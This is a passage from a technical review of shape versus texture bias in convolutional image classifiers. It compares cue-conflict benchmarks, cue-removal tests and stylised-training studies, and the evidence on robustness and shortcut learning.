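| White, object reduced to 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

With a white background, the same network followed shape twice as often as texture. The white background makes the outline stand out, so it strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. Shrinking the object favours shape because halving its width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area.

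In earlier tests, networks still followed texture when it filled a plain silhouette on an empty background. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body. Style transfer preserves these contours, but a silhouette has none.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background to white in steps and used a test modelled on experiments with children. In each trial, a network processes a reference image, an image with the same shape and another with the same texture. The trial counts as a shape decision if the network's internal responses to the reference are closer to those for the image with the same shape. ResNet-50 made shape decisions in about 2 percent of trials with the full background and slightly more than half with a white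 one. Every other network they tested also made more shape decisions with the white background.

However, an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights favoured shape too, so a high score on this test does not require knowledge of objects. One possible reason was that the reference and the shape match occupied the same pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, but all the networks still favoured shape. They also found that the background had much the same effect when they used the original classification method.

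In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) compared 86 networks on images with and without the textured background. Removing the background consistently and substantially increased shape bias. For ordinary networks, it raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did.

The choice of background can thus move ResNet-50 from a clear texture bias to a clear shape bias. No setting is obviously neutral, because nobody knows how much texture is equivalent to a given outline. But the background alone can't explain the difference between ResNet-50 and the human observers, who saw the same textured backgrounds and still followed shape in 96 percent of their decisions.

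Burgert and colleagues suspect that the answer screen contributed to it. The screen's icons showed each category as a silhouette, which may have encouraged observers to match shapes, especially when they were unsure. This is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test with written names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Shape leaks into the texture

Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of chairs, in which contours and parts of silhouettes from the chair picture remain. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair's outline, but the test counts the answer as based on texture.

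In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues looked for this leakage across many networks. For each class, they compared accuracy on the cue-conflict images with accuracy on silhouettes, which convey global shape, and on edge drawings, which also convey local shape. Classes whose shape was easy to recognise in the cue-conflict images tended to be easy to recognise as edge drawings, but not as silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images.

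A correlation across classes is indirect evidence, since a class could be easy in several kinds of image for unrelated reasons. Still, it suggests that local contours make up most of the "shape" in these images and some of the "texture".

The two cues are also not always recognisable. Kim and colleagues point to a keyboard obscured by elephant texture and a bear obscured by clock texture. They attribute part of the problem to the categories, which came from earlier work on damaged images. Objects in these categories have solid, distinctive outlines, but many have surfaces that do little to identify them. A boat and a car, for example, can both be smooth metal.

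In an online study, 22 people tried to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent. They also agreed with each other much less about the texture than about the shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

### What the score leaves out

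Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how many of the cues a network recognises. Kim and colleagues compare a network that gives 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers with one that gives 80 percent shape answers and 20 percent texture answers. Both have a shape bias of 80 percent, although the second recognises ten times as many cues.

Shape bias can also rise when a network recognises fewer shapes. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the object from 50 to 25 percent of its size, the share of shape answers fell from 50.1 to 38.0 percent, but shape bias rose from 87.7 to 89.1 percent because texture answers fell proportionally more. Kim and colleagues saw something similar as they reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on photographs fell, while shape bias on cue-conflict images rose.

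The score also excludes errors that match neither cue. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found a higher shape bias in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, but the ResNet's full pattern of errors was more similar to that of people.

Another complaint is that the usual scoring ignores every ImageNet class outside the test's 16 categories. If a model ranks rabbit first and cat second, and rabbit is not among the 16, the scoring program treats "cat" as the model's answer.

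The table compares the two ways of scoring, using figures from Kim and colleagues. Adversarial training means training on images with small changes designed to cause errors. The last row shows the network trained with the largest changes of one type.

| Network | Shape bias, preselected classes | Shape bias, all classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.4% | 26.1% |
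| InceptionV3 | 50.4% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 73.8% | 90.3% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between the first and last networks grows from 52 to 73 percentage points. InceptionV3 moves from almost no preference to a modest preference for shape. Human observers also had only 16 choices, so using the preselected classes makes sense when comparing networks with people. Leaving all the labels available is better for learning how a network normally classifies images.

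### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) take ordinary photographs, weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains, so their test doesn't need images with conflicting cues.

They weaken shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall arrangement but leaves large parts intact, so they use it to weaken global shape. A six-by-six grid also breaks up many of the parts, so they use it to weaken local shape. Texture is harder to isolate. They weaken it with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations while keeping strong edges. They remove colour by converting the image to greyscale.

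Twenty people each classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, seeing only one version of each photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the answer screen had written category names and a "not clear" button. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and two versions of ResNet-50 kept. The modern version was trained for longer, on images altered in more varied ways.

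| Weakened cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, not texture. They also conclude that this reliance is not fixed by the architecture, since better training more than doubled the accuracy the network kept when they disrupted local shape. But architecture may still matter, because EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks, kept only 24 and 22 percent despite elaborate training.

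The comparison between texture and shape is less even than it appears in the table. Burgert and colleagues measured how strongly each alteration affects an image, on a scale where the untouched photograph scores 1. A bilateral filter with almost the same settings left a texture score of 0.52, while the six-by-six shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the filter seems to have removed about half the texture and the shuffle most of the shape. Strong patterns such as zebra stripes may survive the filter because it keeps edges. This imbalance could help explain why Jiang and colleagues found more reliance on texture when they made the alterations equally damaging.

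Shuffling also creates new edges between the squares. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines on photographs without moving anything. With an eight-by-eight grid, ResNet-50 kept 54 percent of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7 percent with shuffling, so both the lines and the shuffling reduced accuracy. Burgert and colleagues note that the lines also interrupt some contours, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the added edges.

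The choice of photographs matters too. Most were the images in each category that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they are unusually easy for that network. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62 percent of accuracy remained without texture and 24 percent without local shape. So texture mattered more than the 80 percent in the table suggests, although 88 percent of the classes still depended more on local shape.

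These figures are fairly strong evidence that ResNet-50 does not depend on texture alone. They are weaker evidence that local shape matters more, because the method severely damages local shape. They do not show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict.

One advantage of this method is that it also works on images without a distinct object. Burgert and colleagues trained networks from scratch on five medical datasets and five collections of aerial and satellite images:

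- In most of the medical datasets, removing colour caused a large fall in accuracy. The exception was chest X-rays, which were already grey. Weakening texture did moderate harm on tissue and blood-cell images but little on images of retinas and skin.
- In all five aerial and satellite datasets, weakening texture caused a large fall. Colour also mattered, while shape mattered less than in ordinary photographs.

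These results make sense because the labels include farmland and residential areas, which are largely repeating patterns. A network that relies on texture to recognise them is not necessarily using a shortcut. Pretraining also had an effect, as aerial networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20 percent less accuracy without texture or colour than those trained from scratch.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations weaken cues without eliminating them, and may introduce artefacts. They also note that some modern training methods cover or replace parts of the training images, which resembles shuffling and may have prepared those networks for the test. Finally, they acknowledge that we can learn little about how people recognise objects in daily life from brief exposures and 16 categories.

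### Showing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. For the shape images, they blurred the surface of each object and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. The benchmark has 300 images per class, or 6,000 in all.

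The cues are much easier to recognise than those in cue-conflict images. People named the shapes correctly 99 percent of the time (agreement 0.98) and the textures 87 percent of the time (agreement 0.80). When choosing among all ImageNet labels, convolutional networks averaged 46 percent accuracy on shape and 63 percent on texture, compared with 4 and 21 percent on cue-conflict images.

The score, called sensitivity, uses the rank of the correct label in the network's list of answers. For N images it is:

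sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

If a network ranks the correct label first, second and tenth on three shape images, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53. If the ranks on three texture images are first, first and fifth, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1/5) / 3, or 0.73. Under ordinary accuracy, second and tenth place would both count as equally wrong.

Kim and colleagues also divide shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities and call the result shape preference. In the example, it is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.73), or 0.42. In the terms used here, however, this is a ratio of two abilities. No image contains both cues, so the test cannot show which cue the network would follow if they conflicted.

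The next table shows how far the two benchmarks can diverge.

| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BagNet-9 | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, photographs and stylised images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-9 can barely recognise shape, as expected, because it sees only small patches of an image. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognises shape and texture about equally well. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias on cue-conflict images, but it recognises shape less well than the ordinary ResNet-50.

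This benchmark also helps clarify conflicting evidence about whether relying on shape makes networks more accurate. Kim and colleagues first compared 32 ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. Those with a stronger preference for texture on cue-conflict images tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. When they instead kept the training fixed and varied the architecture, networks with a stronger preference for shape were more accurate.

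The choice of networks in each comparison probably explains part of this reversal. Twelve of the 32 ResNet-50 networks were adversarially trained, which raises shape bias on cue-conflict images and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The comparison of architectures includes BagNets, which have very low shape bias and low accuracy. On REFINED-BIAS, networks with a stronger shape preference tended to be more accurate in both comparisons. Among the 32 ResNet-50 networks, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so they had not simply replaced one cue with the other.

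There are also reasons to be cautious about the new benchmark. Kim and colleagues judge it partly by whether it shows, as they expect, that four kinds of training raise shape preference and adversarial training does not. If that expectation is wrong, agreement with it counts against the benchmark. The result also depends on which classes are used. When they used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training produced a statistically significant change. They defend selecting distinctive classes by arguing that people must be able to recognise a cue before anyone can test a network on it, but this selection means that the scores describe recognition of unusually distinctive shapes and textures.

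### Recognising the whole arrangement

A contour drawing contains small details as well as the overall outline, so a network can recognise it without using the whole shape. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that prevents this. Each image consists of 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

A diffusion model generated these pairs. At every step, the model predicts how to remove noise from the image in both arrangements of its patches, with a different animal as the target for each. A program combines the two predictions, so the patches gradually come to fit both pictures.

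The score is the share of pairs in which a network recognises both animals. Because the patches are the same, a network that ignored their arrangement would give the same answer twice and could not get a pair right. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 12 of the 72 pairs (16.7 percent). BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 percent, which suggests that a network can't solve the task from the patterns where neighbouring patches meet. The best networks came close to the human score. A standard vision transformer scored only 23.6 percent, so a network that can combine distant patches won't necessarily use their arrangement.

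Adversarial training and training on stylised images both increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. When Doshi and colleagues traced which parts of an image influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, they often found small, richly textured fragments rather than the whole object. Kim and colleagues, however, found that shape sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 0.73 after stylised training. A likely explanation is that such training helps a network recognise contours without teaching it much about how the parts fit together.

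Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the new score was 0.64. The new score correlated more strongly than shape bias (0.76 against 0.32) with whether a network relies on the object or its background. But 72 pairs of painted animals are a narrow sample, and Doshi and colleagues accept that the diffusion model limits which arrangements they can test.

### The case that texture still wins

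In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the original claim about texture. Kayyam accepts that the textured backgrounds of the cue-conflict images are a flaw, but thinks the alternative of Burgert and colleagues is also flawed because it removes neither cue completely. Kayyam prefers the design of Baker and colleagues, who confined the texture to the object and left the background plain.

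Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either cue was enough to identify the class. The objects varied in size and position. There were 5,000 training images, and Kayyam averaged the results over ten runs. The networks then classified four kinds of test image:

1. Shape and texture together, as in training.
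2. The pairing reversed, such as a dotted square.
3. Texture alone, covering the whole image.
4. Shape alone, without its usual texture.

Accuracy was nearly perfect on images that kept the original pairing of shape and texture, but collapsed when the pairing was reversed, because the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The networks therefore relied more on texture whether Kayyam set the cues against each other or removed one of them. Tests with textured handwritten digits and clothing gave the same result.

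These images avoid a textured background, leakage from style transfer and unrecognisable objects, but they are so small that few pixels distinguish one shape from another. A circle and a square that are both ten pixels wide differ in only about 21 of 100 pixels, all near the corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole surface. Wolff and Wolff found that networks follow the cue with more pixels, so this imbalance could explain much of the result without any special bias towards texture. The texture-only images add to the imbalance because the texture fills the entire picture.

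Wolff and Wolff also used simple artificial images, and found no general preference for texture once they matched the pixel counts. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of features can produce either result. Neither is direct evidence of what a network learns from a million photographs.

Kayyam attributes the bias to architecture, arguing that convolutional networks detect small local patterns and discard much of the information about where they occur. However, the texture-only images were also easier for the other networks in the experiment, including a simple fully connected one without convolutions. If such a network favours texture too, convolution cannot be the whole cause. Hermann and colleagues had also found that convolutional networks learn large letters at least as well as the small letters that fill them.

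A version of the network with fewer active units followed shape more often on the squares and circles, but not on the digits and clothing. Doshi and colleagues found a similar limit in larger networks, where keeping only the most active units raised shape bias without improving recognition of rearranged patches.

Kayyam's conceptual argument is stronger than the experiment. A network can be sensitive to shape and still follow texture when the two conflict, so finding shape information in a network does not refute a texture preference. Kayyam adds in the abstract of *Position* that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments, not the structure of the whole object. The evidence from Baker and colleagues and from the rearranged animals supports this for several networks trained on photographs, more convincingly than the 28-pixel images do.

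Images made without style transfer also support this. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes 120,000 pictures of three-dimensional computer models with substituted textures, in which shape is visible in shading and inner contours as well as in the outline. This paper, too, reports that people give more weight to shape and that networks are more biased towards texture.

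### Which claims survive

Several statements about texture bias sound alike but need different evidence. The table applies the distinction to an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Claim | Property | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| It follows texture more than people do on the original cue-conflict images | Preference | Holds, though the answer icons may have enlarged the difference |
| It follows texture whenever texture and shape conflict | Preference | False, since it mostly follows shape when the background is white |
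| It depends almost entirely on texture | Reliance | False, since it keeps most of its accuracy when texture is weakened |
| It depends more on local shape than on texture | Reliance | Uncertain, because the alterations do unequal damage |
| It cannot recognise shape | Ability | False for contours, on which it does about as well as on texture |
| It makes good use of an object's overall arrangement | Ability | Unlikely, since it recognised both animals in only 12 of 72 pairs |

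*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence that networks can recognise shape. It found that a convolutional network learns most of its shape information early in training and encodes much of it in its last few layers. However, this finding is of little use for predicting which cue the network will follow when shape and texture conflict.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as shape. Burgert and colleagues include local contours, such as the edge of an ear, and so find that ResNet-50 relies mainly on shape. Kayyam counts only the structure of the whole object and finds that networks neglect it. Both can be right about the same network. Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 kept 83 percent of its accuracy after a three-by-three shuffle. But people kept 97 percent, so a small loss on that test does not prove that an observer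 cannot use the whole shape. The animal pairs test this better, because the patches alone cannot provide both answers.

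## Does training on stylised images make classifiers more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network that relies more on shape should be more accurate and more robust. They compared four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
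| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score comes from Pascal VOC, a benchmark where a program must draw a box around each object and name it. The corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. The corruption error expresses a network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

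Training on both stylised images and photographs reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions, although none of them appeared in the training images. Further training on photographs then gave the best accuracy and detection, but lost some of that robustness. The gain of 0.59 points on ImageNet is small, and this version had also trained for much longer than the ordinary network. The gain of 4.4 points in detection is stronger evidence of an improvement.

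Training on stylised images alone gave mixed results. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on photographs with added noise, lowered contrast, filtering or warping. The network trained only on stylised images beat the ordinary one on every kind of distortion except blur, and it approached human accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it did better on ten corruptions but so much worse on others that its average was slightly worse. The ordinary network's error was 74.7 for out-of-focus blur and 56.6 for changes in brightness, while the stylised network's was 88.8 and 79.0. The stylised network's higher error partly reflects its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs.

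Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains to reliance on shape. They argue that noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its outline fairly stable. They also expect shape to help in object detection, because the correct bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects.

Their own figures do not fit this explanation well. The network trained only on stylised images had by far the strongest shape bias, 81 percent, but it showed no improvement in detection and had the highest corruption error. Training on both kinds of image gave the lowest corruption error, yet Kim and colleagues later measured a shape bias of only 37 percent for such a network. Stylised images also make the training set more varied, which could improve robustness whichever cue the network uses.

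### Separating shape from style

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to test the two explanations separately. They needed training images that encourage a network to use shape but have no painted style, so they used edge maps, which are white outlines on black. They also applied painted styles to the edge maps and blended the results half and half with the original photographs.

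The networks were small ResNets trained on 20 ImageNet classes. Each one except the ordinary network trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of altered images and photographs. All reached about 87 percent accuracy on undamaged photographs, so differences in general ability can't explain the results. The middle columns of the table show answer counts for 100 cue-conflict images.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
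|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one, but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Adding style to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variation in style produces the robustness, and that shape bias is a by-product.

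The comparison between edge maps and stylised photographs is not decisive, because the result depends on how shape bias is measured. Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, and training on edge maps produces more of them. On the usual shape-bias score, however, training on stylised photographs gives 94 percent and training on edge maps gives 75 percent. Edge maps also look very different from photographs, and Mummadi and colleagues gave them only a hundredth of the normal weight in the second stage of training, because a higher weight reduced accuracy on photographs. A network could learn to use outlines in edge maps without using them much in photographs.

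The last row of the table is better evidence. The network trained on blended images gave fewer shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs and had a lower score (63 percent), but it was at least as robust. With a ResNet-50, the two methods were nearly equal, at 78.1 and 78.2 percent. With the smaller MobileNetV2, blended images did about two points worse. In a larger test with 200 classes, starting with edge maps and then adding stylised photographs produced more shape answers than stylised photographs alone, but lower accuracy on corrupted images (47.7 against 52.4 percent).

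Mummadi and colleagues also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift each channel in its normalisation layers, separately for each kind of corruption. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43 to 77 percent. This suggests that the network already had features that work on blurred images but gave them too little weight. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the network was trained on the same corruption it was tested on. Retraining the same numbers on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

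### What the style pictures contribute

If variety is what matters, the style images need not be paintings. Mummadi and colleagues found that styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well. Lin and colleagues found the same with three style-transfer methods, provided they had enough photographs. Photographs matched and sometimes outperformed paintings as a source of styles on their large materials dataset, but paintings kept an advantage on the much smaller PACS dataset.

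Lin and colleagues then compared stylised photographs with real paintings as extra training data. For the results below, they used SACL, a style-transfer method that trains a separate model for each artist. They tested the networks on corrupted images and on uncorrupted photographs from other collections, which differ from the training photographs in viewpoint, scale and lighting.

| Training images | Materials, corrupted | Materials, new photographs | PACS, corrupted | PACS, new photographs |
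|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | 54.7% | 41.3% | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| Photographs and stylised copies | 62.7% | 34.5% | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| Photographs and real paintings | 57.9% | 43.9% | 79.7% | 85.4% |

Stylised copies gave the largest gains on corrupted images but reduced accuracy on new photographs in both datasets. AdaIN had the same drawback. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the viewpoints and lighting of the original photographs, because it processes each scene twice, once as a photograph and once as a stylised copy. Paintings show different scenes, and the painter's emphasis on the main objects may teach a network to attend to them. Lin and colleagues did not test either explanation directly, but the result seriously limits the claim that stylisation makes networks robust, because it also makes them more fragile under some changes.

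Another experiment points to faint patterns in the stylised images, which a person would not notice and which have little to do with shape or visible style, as the source of much of the protection against noise. Lin and colleagues removed the finest detail from the stylised images, which left them looking the same at a glance, and trained new networks on the filtered versions. On materials, accuracy under noise fell from 61.9 to 45.8 percent, close to the 43.7 percent of a network trained only on photographs. On PACS it fell from 86.0 to 77.6 percent, still well above the 62.6 percent without stylised copies. Accuracy under blur and weather effects hardly changed. The decoder may have introduced the faint patterns, since networks of that type often leave such traces.

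### Shape bias across 48 networks

These experiments compare a few training sets. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a general relationship between shape bias and robustness across 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data, because differences in architecture could affect shape bias and robustness separately and create a misleading correlation. The networks differed in training method, including training on stylised images, adversarial training and modern recipes that combine many small improvements.

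Shape bias did not predict performance in general. The clearest pattern was that more shape-biased networks did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adversarially trained networks did best on drawings and on most measures of robustness to attack when their shape bias was about 50 percent. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on drawings, paintings and stylised images, but not with accuracy on corrupted photographs.

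The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81 percent and classified 39.8 percent of the corrupted images correctly. A network trained with a modern recipe had a shape bias of 17 percent but classified 50.0 percent correctly. The best result, 59.5 percent, came from combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training photographs in many random ways.

Gavrikov and Keuper also retested the networks of Geirhos and colleagues on a stylised test set with 16 categories. The network trained on both stylised images and photographs scored 91 percent. After further training on photographs, it scored only 45 percent, against 37 percent for an ordinary network. This further-trained version has the best ImageNet accuracy and detection score, but it had lost much of its ability to classify stylised images. A strong reliance on shape is therefore unlikely to explain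 its success, although its earlier training may have left it with better features of some other kind.

Such correlations can't rule out a benefit from shape bias, since the networks differ in many other ways. Gavrikov and Keuper accept that a bias might help in combination with something else even if it does not improve performance alone.

### Stylising synthetic images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined stylisation with other forms of data augmentation. They mixed a million images from a diffusion model with real photographs, then applied AdaIN to a random share of both, using 1,000 paintings. They also used TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour. They drew new styles during training, so the same photograph could appear in a different style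 each time.

They tested this on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The table shows what each component added.

| Added to training | CIFAR-100, undamaged | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| Style transfer | 78.9% | 62.3% | 34.8% |
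| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% | 39.4% |
| Synthetic images and style transfer | 81.3% | 63.7% | 39.2% |
| Synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 82.3% | 67.1% | 45.6% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1% | 70.1% | 44.4% |
| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 48.0% |

Style transfer improved accuracy on corrupted images in every combination, but alone it helped less than TrivialAugment, which is much simpler and preserves most of an object's texture. When combined with the other two components, it added 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on TinyImageNet.

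With longer training, and with added noise and erased patches on the CIFAR datasets, Siedel and colleagues outperformed the previous best method, NoisyMix, on corrupted images after equally long training. The advantage was small on CIFAR-10 (93.54 percent against 92.8), wider on CIFAR-100 (74.9 against 72.8) and large on TinyImageNet (50.15 against 41.3). The TinyImageNet score comes from Siedel and colleagues' table of results; their abstract gives 50.86 percent.

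Stylisation also made the synthetic images much less realistic by the standard measure, Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images. For CIFAR-10, the distance grew from 2.5 with no images stylised to 52 with all of them stylised. Yet networks often learned more from the stylised versions. Siedel and colleagues think that diffusion models produce good shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that replacing the textures lets a network learn from the shapes. This is plausible, but they measured accuracy, not which cues the networks used, so greater variety in the training images would explain the results equally well.

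More variety can reduce robustness, however. When Siedel and colleagues added Mixup and CutMix, two methods that combine pairs of training images, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images fell by 2.5 points. Stylising during training also made each pass through the data take more than two and a half times as long. These results come from small images, so they may not hold for full-size photographs.

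### When one shortcut replaces another

A network that can no longer rely on texture may rely on another shortcut instead. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently from the websites of carton factories. None of the test photographs of cartons has one. To test whether networks use the watermark, the researchers added a similar one to every test image. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

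Accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points for the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, the largest increase of any network listed. One possible reason is that style transfer preserves the strokes of the watermark's characters, as it does other strong contours, so the watermark would still predict the label even without the cardboard texture.

By other measures, the watermark affected the same network less than it affected the ordinary one. Its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points when the watermark appeared, against 26.7 for the ordinary network, and the average probability it gave to "carton" across all images rose by 4.9 points, against 7.6. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the difference between 40 and 52 points amounts to six images. Stylised training may have strengthened the watermark shortcut for cartons, but it did not clearly make the network more dependent on watermarks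 in general.

Li and colleagues also built a controlled dataset, UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears against an urban or rural background beside a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so does the object. Only one image in 400 has both a mismatched background and a mismatched object. Several methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one of these cues but increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues propose training on a separate kind of altered image for each shortcut, which requires a list of the shortcuts in advance.

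Nobody can yet predict when the effect will occur. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of image edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field has no theory of what partial coverage achieves. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the usual tests show only that a network avoids a known shortcut, not that it has learned anything relevant to the task. A high score on Stylized-ImageNet has the same limitation.

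### The same images with different labels

One way to separate shape from variety is to keep the training images fixed and change only their labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, did this with cue-conflict images made from pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the texture. A third received a label that mixed the two:

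y = γ · y_shape + (1 − γ) · y_texture

With γ = 0.8, the correct answer for the example is 80 percent chimpanzee and 20 percent lemon. All three networks also trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on sketches, on artistic renditions such as cartoons and toys, and on photographs of materials.

| Labels for the cue-conflict images | Sketches | Renditions | Materials |
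|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No such images | 23.8% | 36.2% | 74.6% |
| Texture | 24.3% | 36.7% | 79.2% |
| Shape | 27.9% | 40.6% | 73.3% |
| Both | 28.4% | 40.8% | 75.8% |

Texture labels barely helped on sketches and renditions, while shape labels added about four points on each. Learning to use shape must have helped, because the images were the same and their variety can't explain the difference. Shape labels also slightly reduced accuracy on materials, so a stronger preference for shape hurts where texture defines the class.

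Mixed labels gave the best overall results. They raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4 to 76.9 percent, while training the ordinary network for twice as long gained nothing. The larger ResNet-152 improved from 78.6 to 79.8 percent, though longer training alone could account for 0.5 points of that gain. ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5. Li and colleagues rewarded the network for recognising both texture and shape, so these results don't fit a simple account in which robustness comes from replacing texture with shape.

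The evidence therefore suggests that stylised training helps for different reasons on different tests. On corrupted photographs, more varied training images explain the gain better than greater use of shape does, and faint high-frequency patterns contribute much of the protection against noise. Methods that leave texture largely intact can match or outperform stylisation, and networks with a weak shape bias can be among the most robust. On sketches and renditions, which lack the usual textures, greater use of shape explains at least part of the gain. The detection result of Geirhos and colleagues remains unexplained. Comparing the shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks on ImageNet-C would test the corruption result directly. If both improved equally over ordinary training, shape could not be the reason.

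## What do stylised groups show about unequal accuracy?

Mussard and colleagues compared seven training methods by worst-group accuracy, using versions of Stylized Meta-Album (SMA) in which each class had one dominant style. They took the methods from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which had tested them on datasets with at most six groups. SMA let them repeat the comparison with up to 144 groups.

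### Seven training methods

ERM, or ordinary training, is the baseline. The other six methods change how much influence particular images have on training.

JTT (just train twice) does this without group labels. It trains a network briefly, on the assumption that a network follows the shortcut early in training and so misclassifies mostly minority images. It then trains a second network on a dataset with several copies of each misclassified image.

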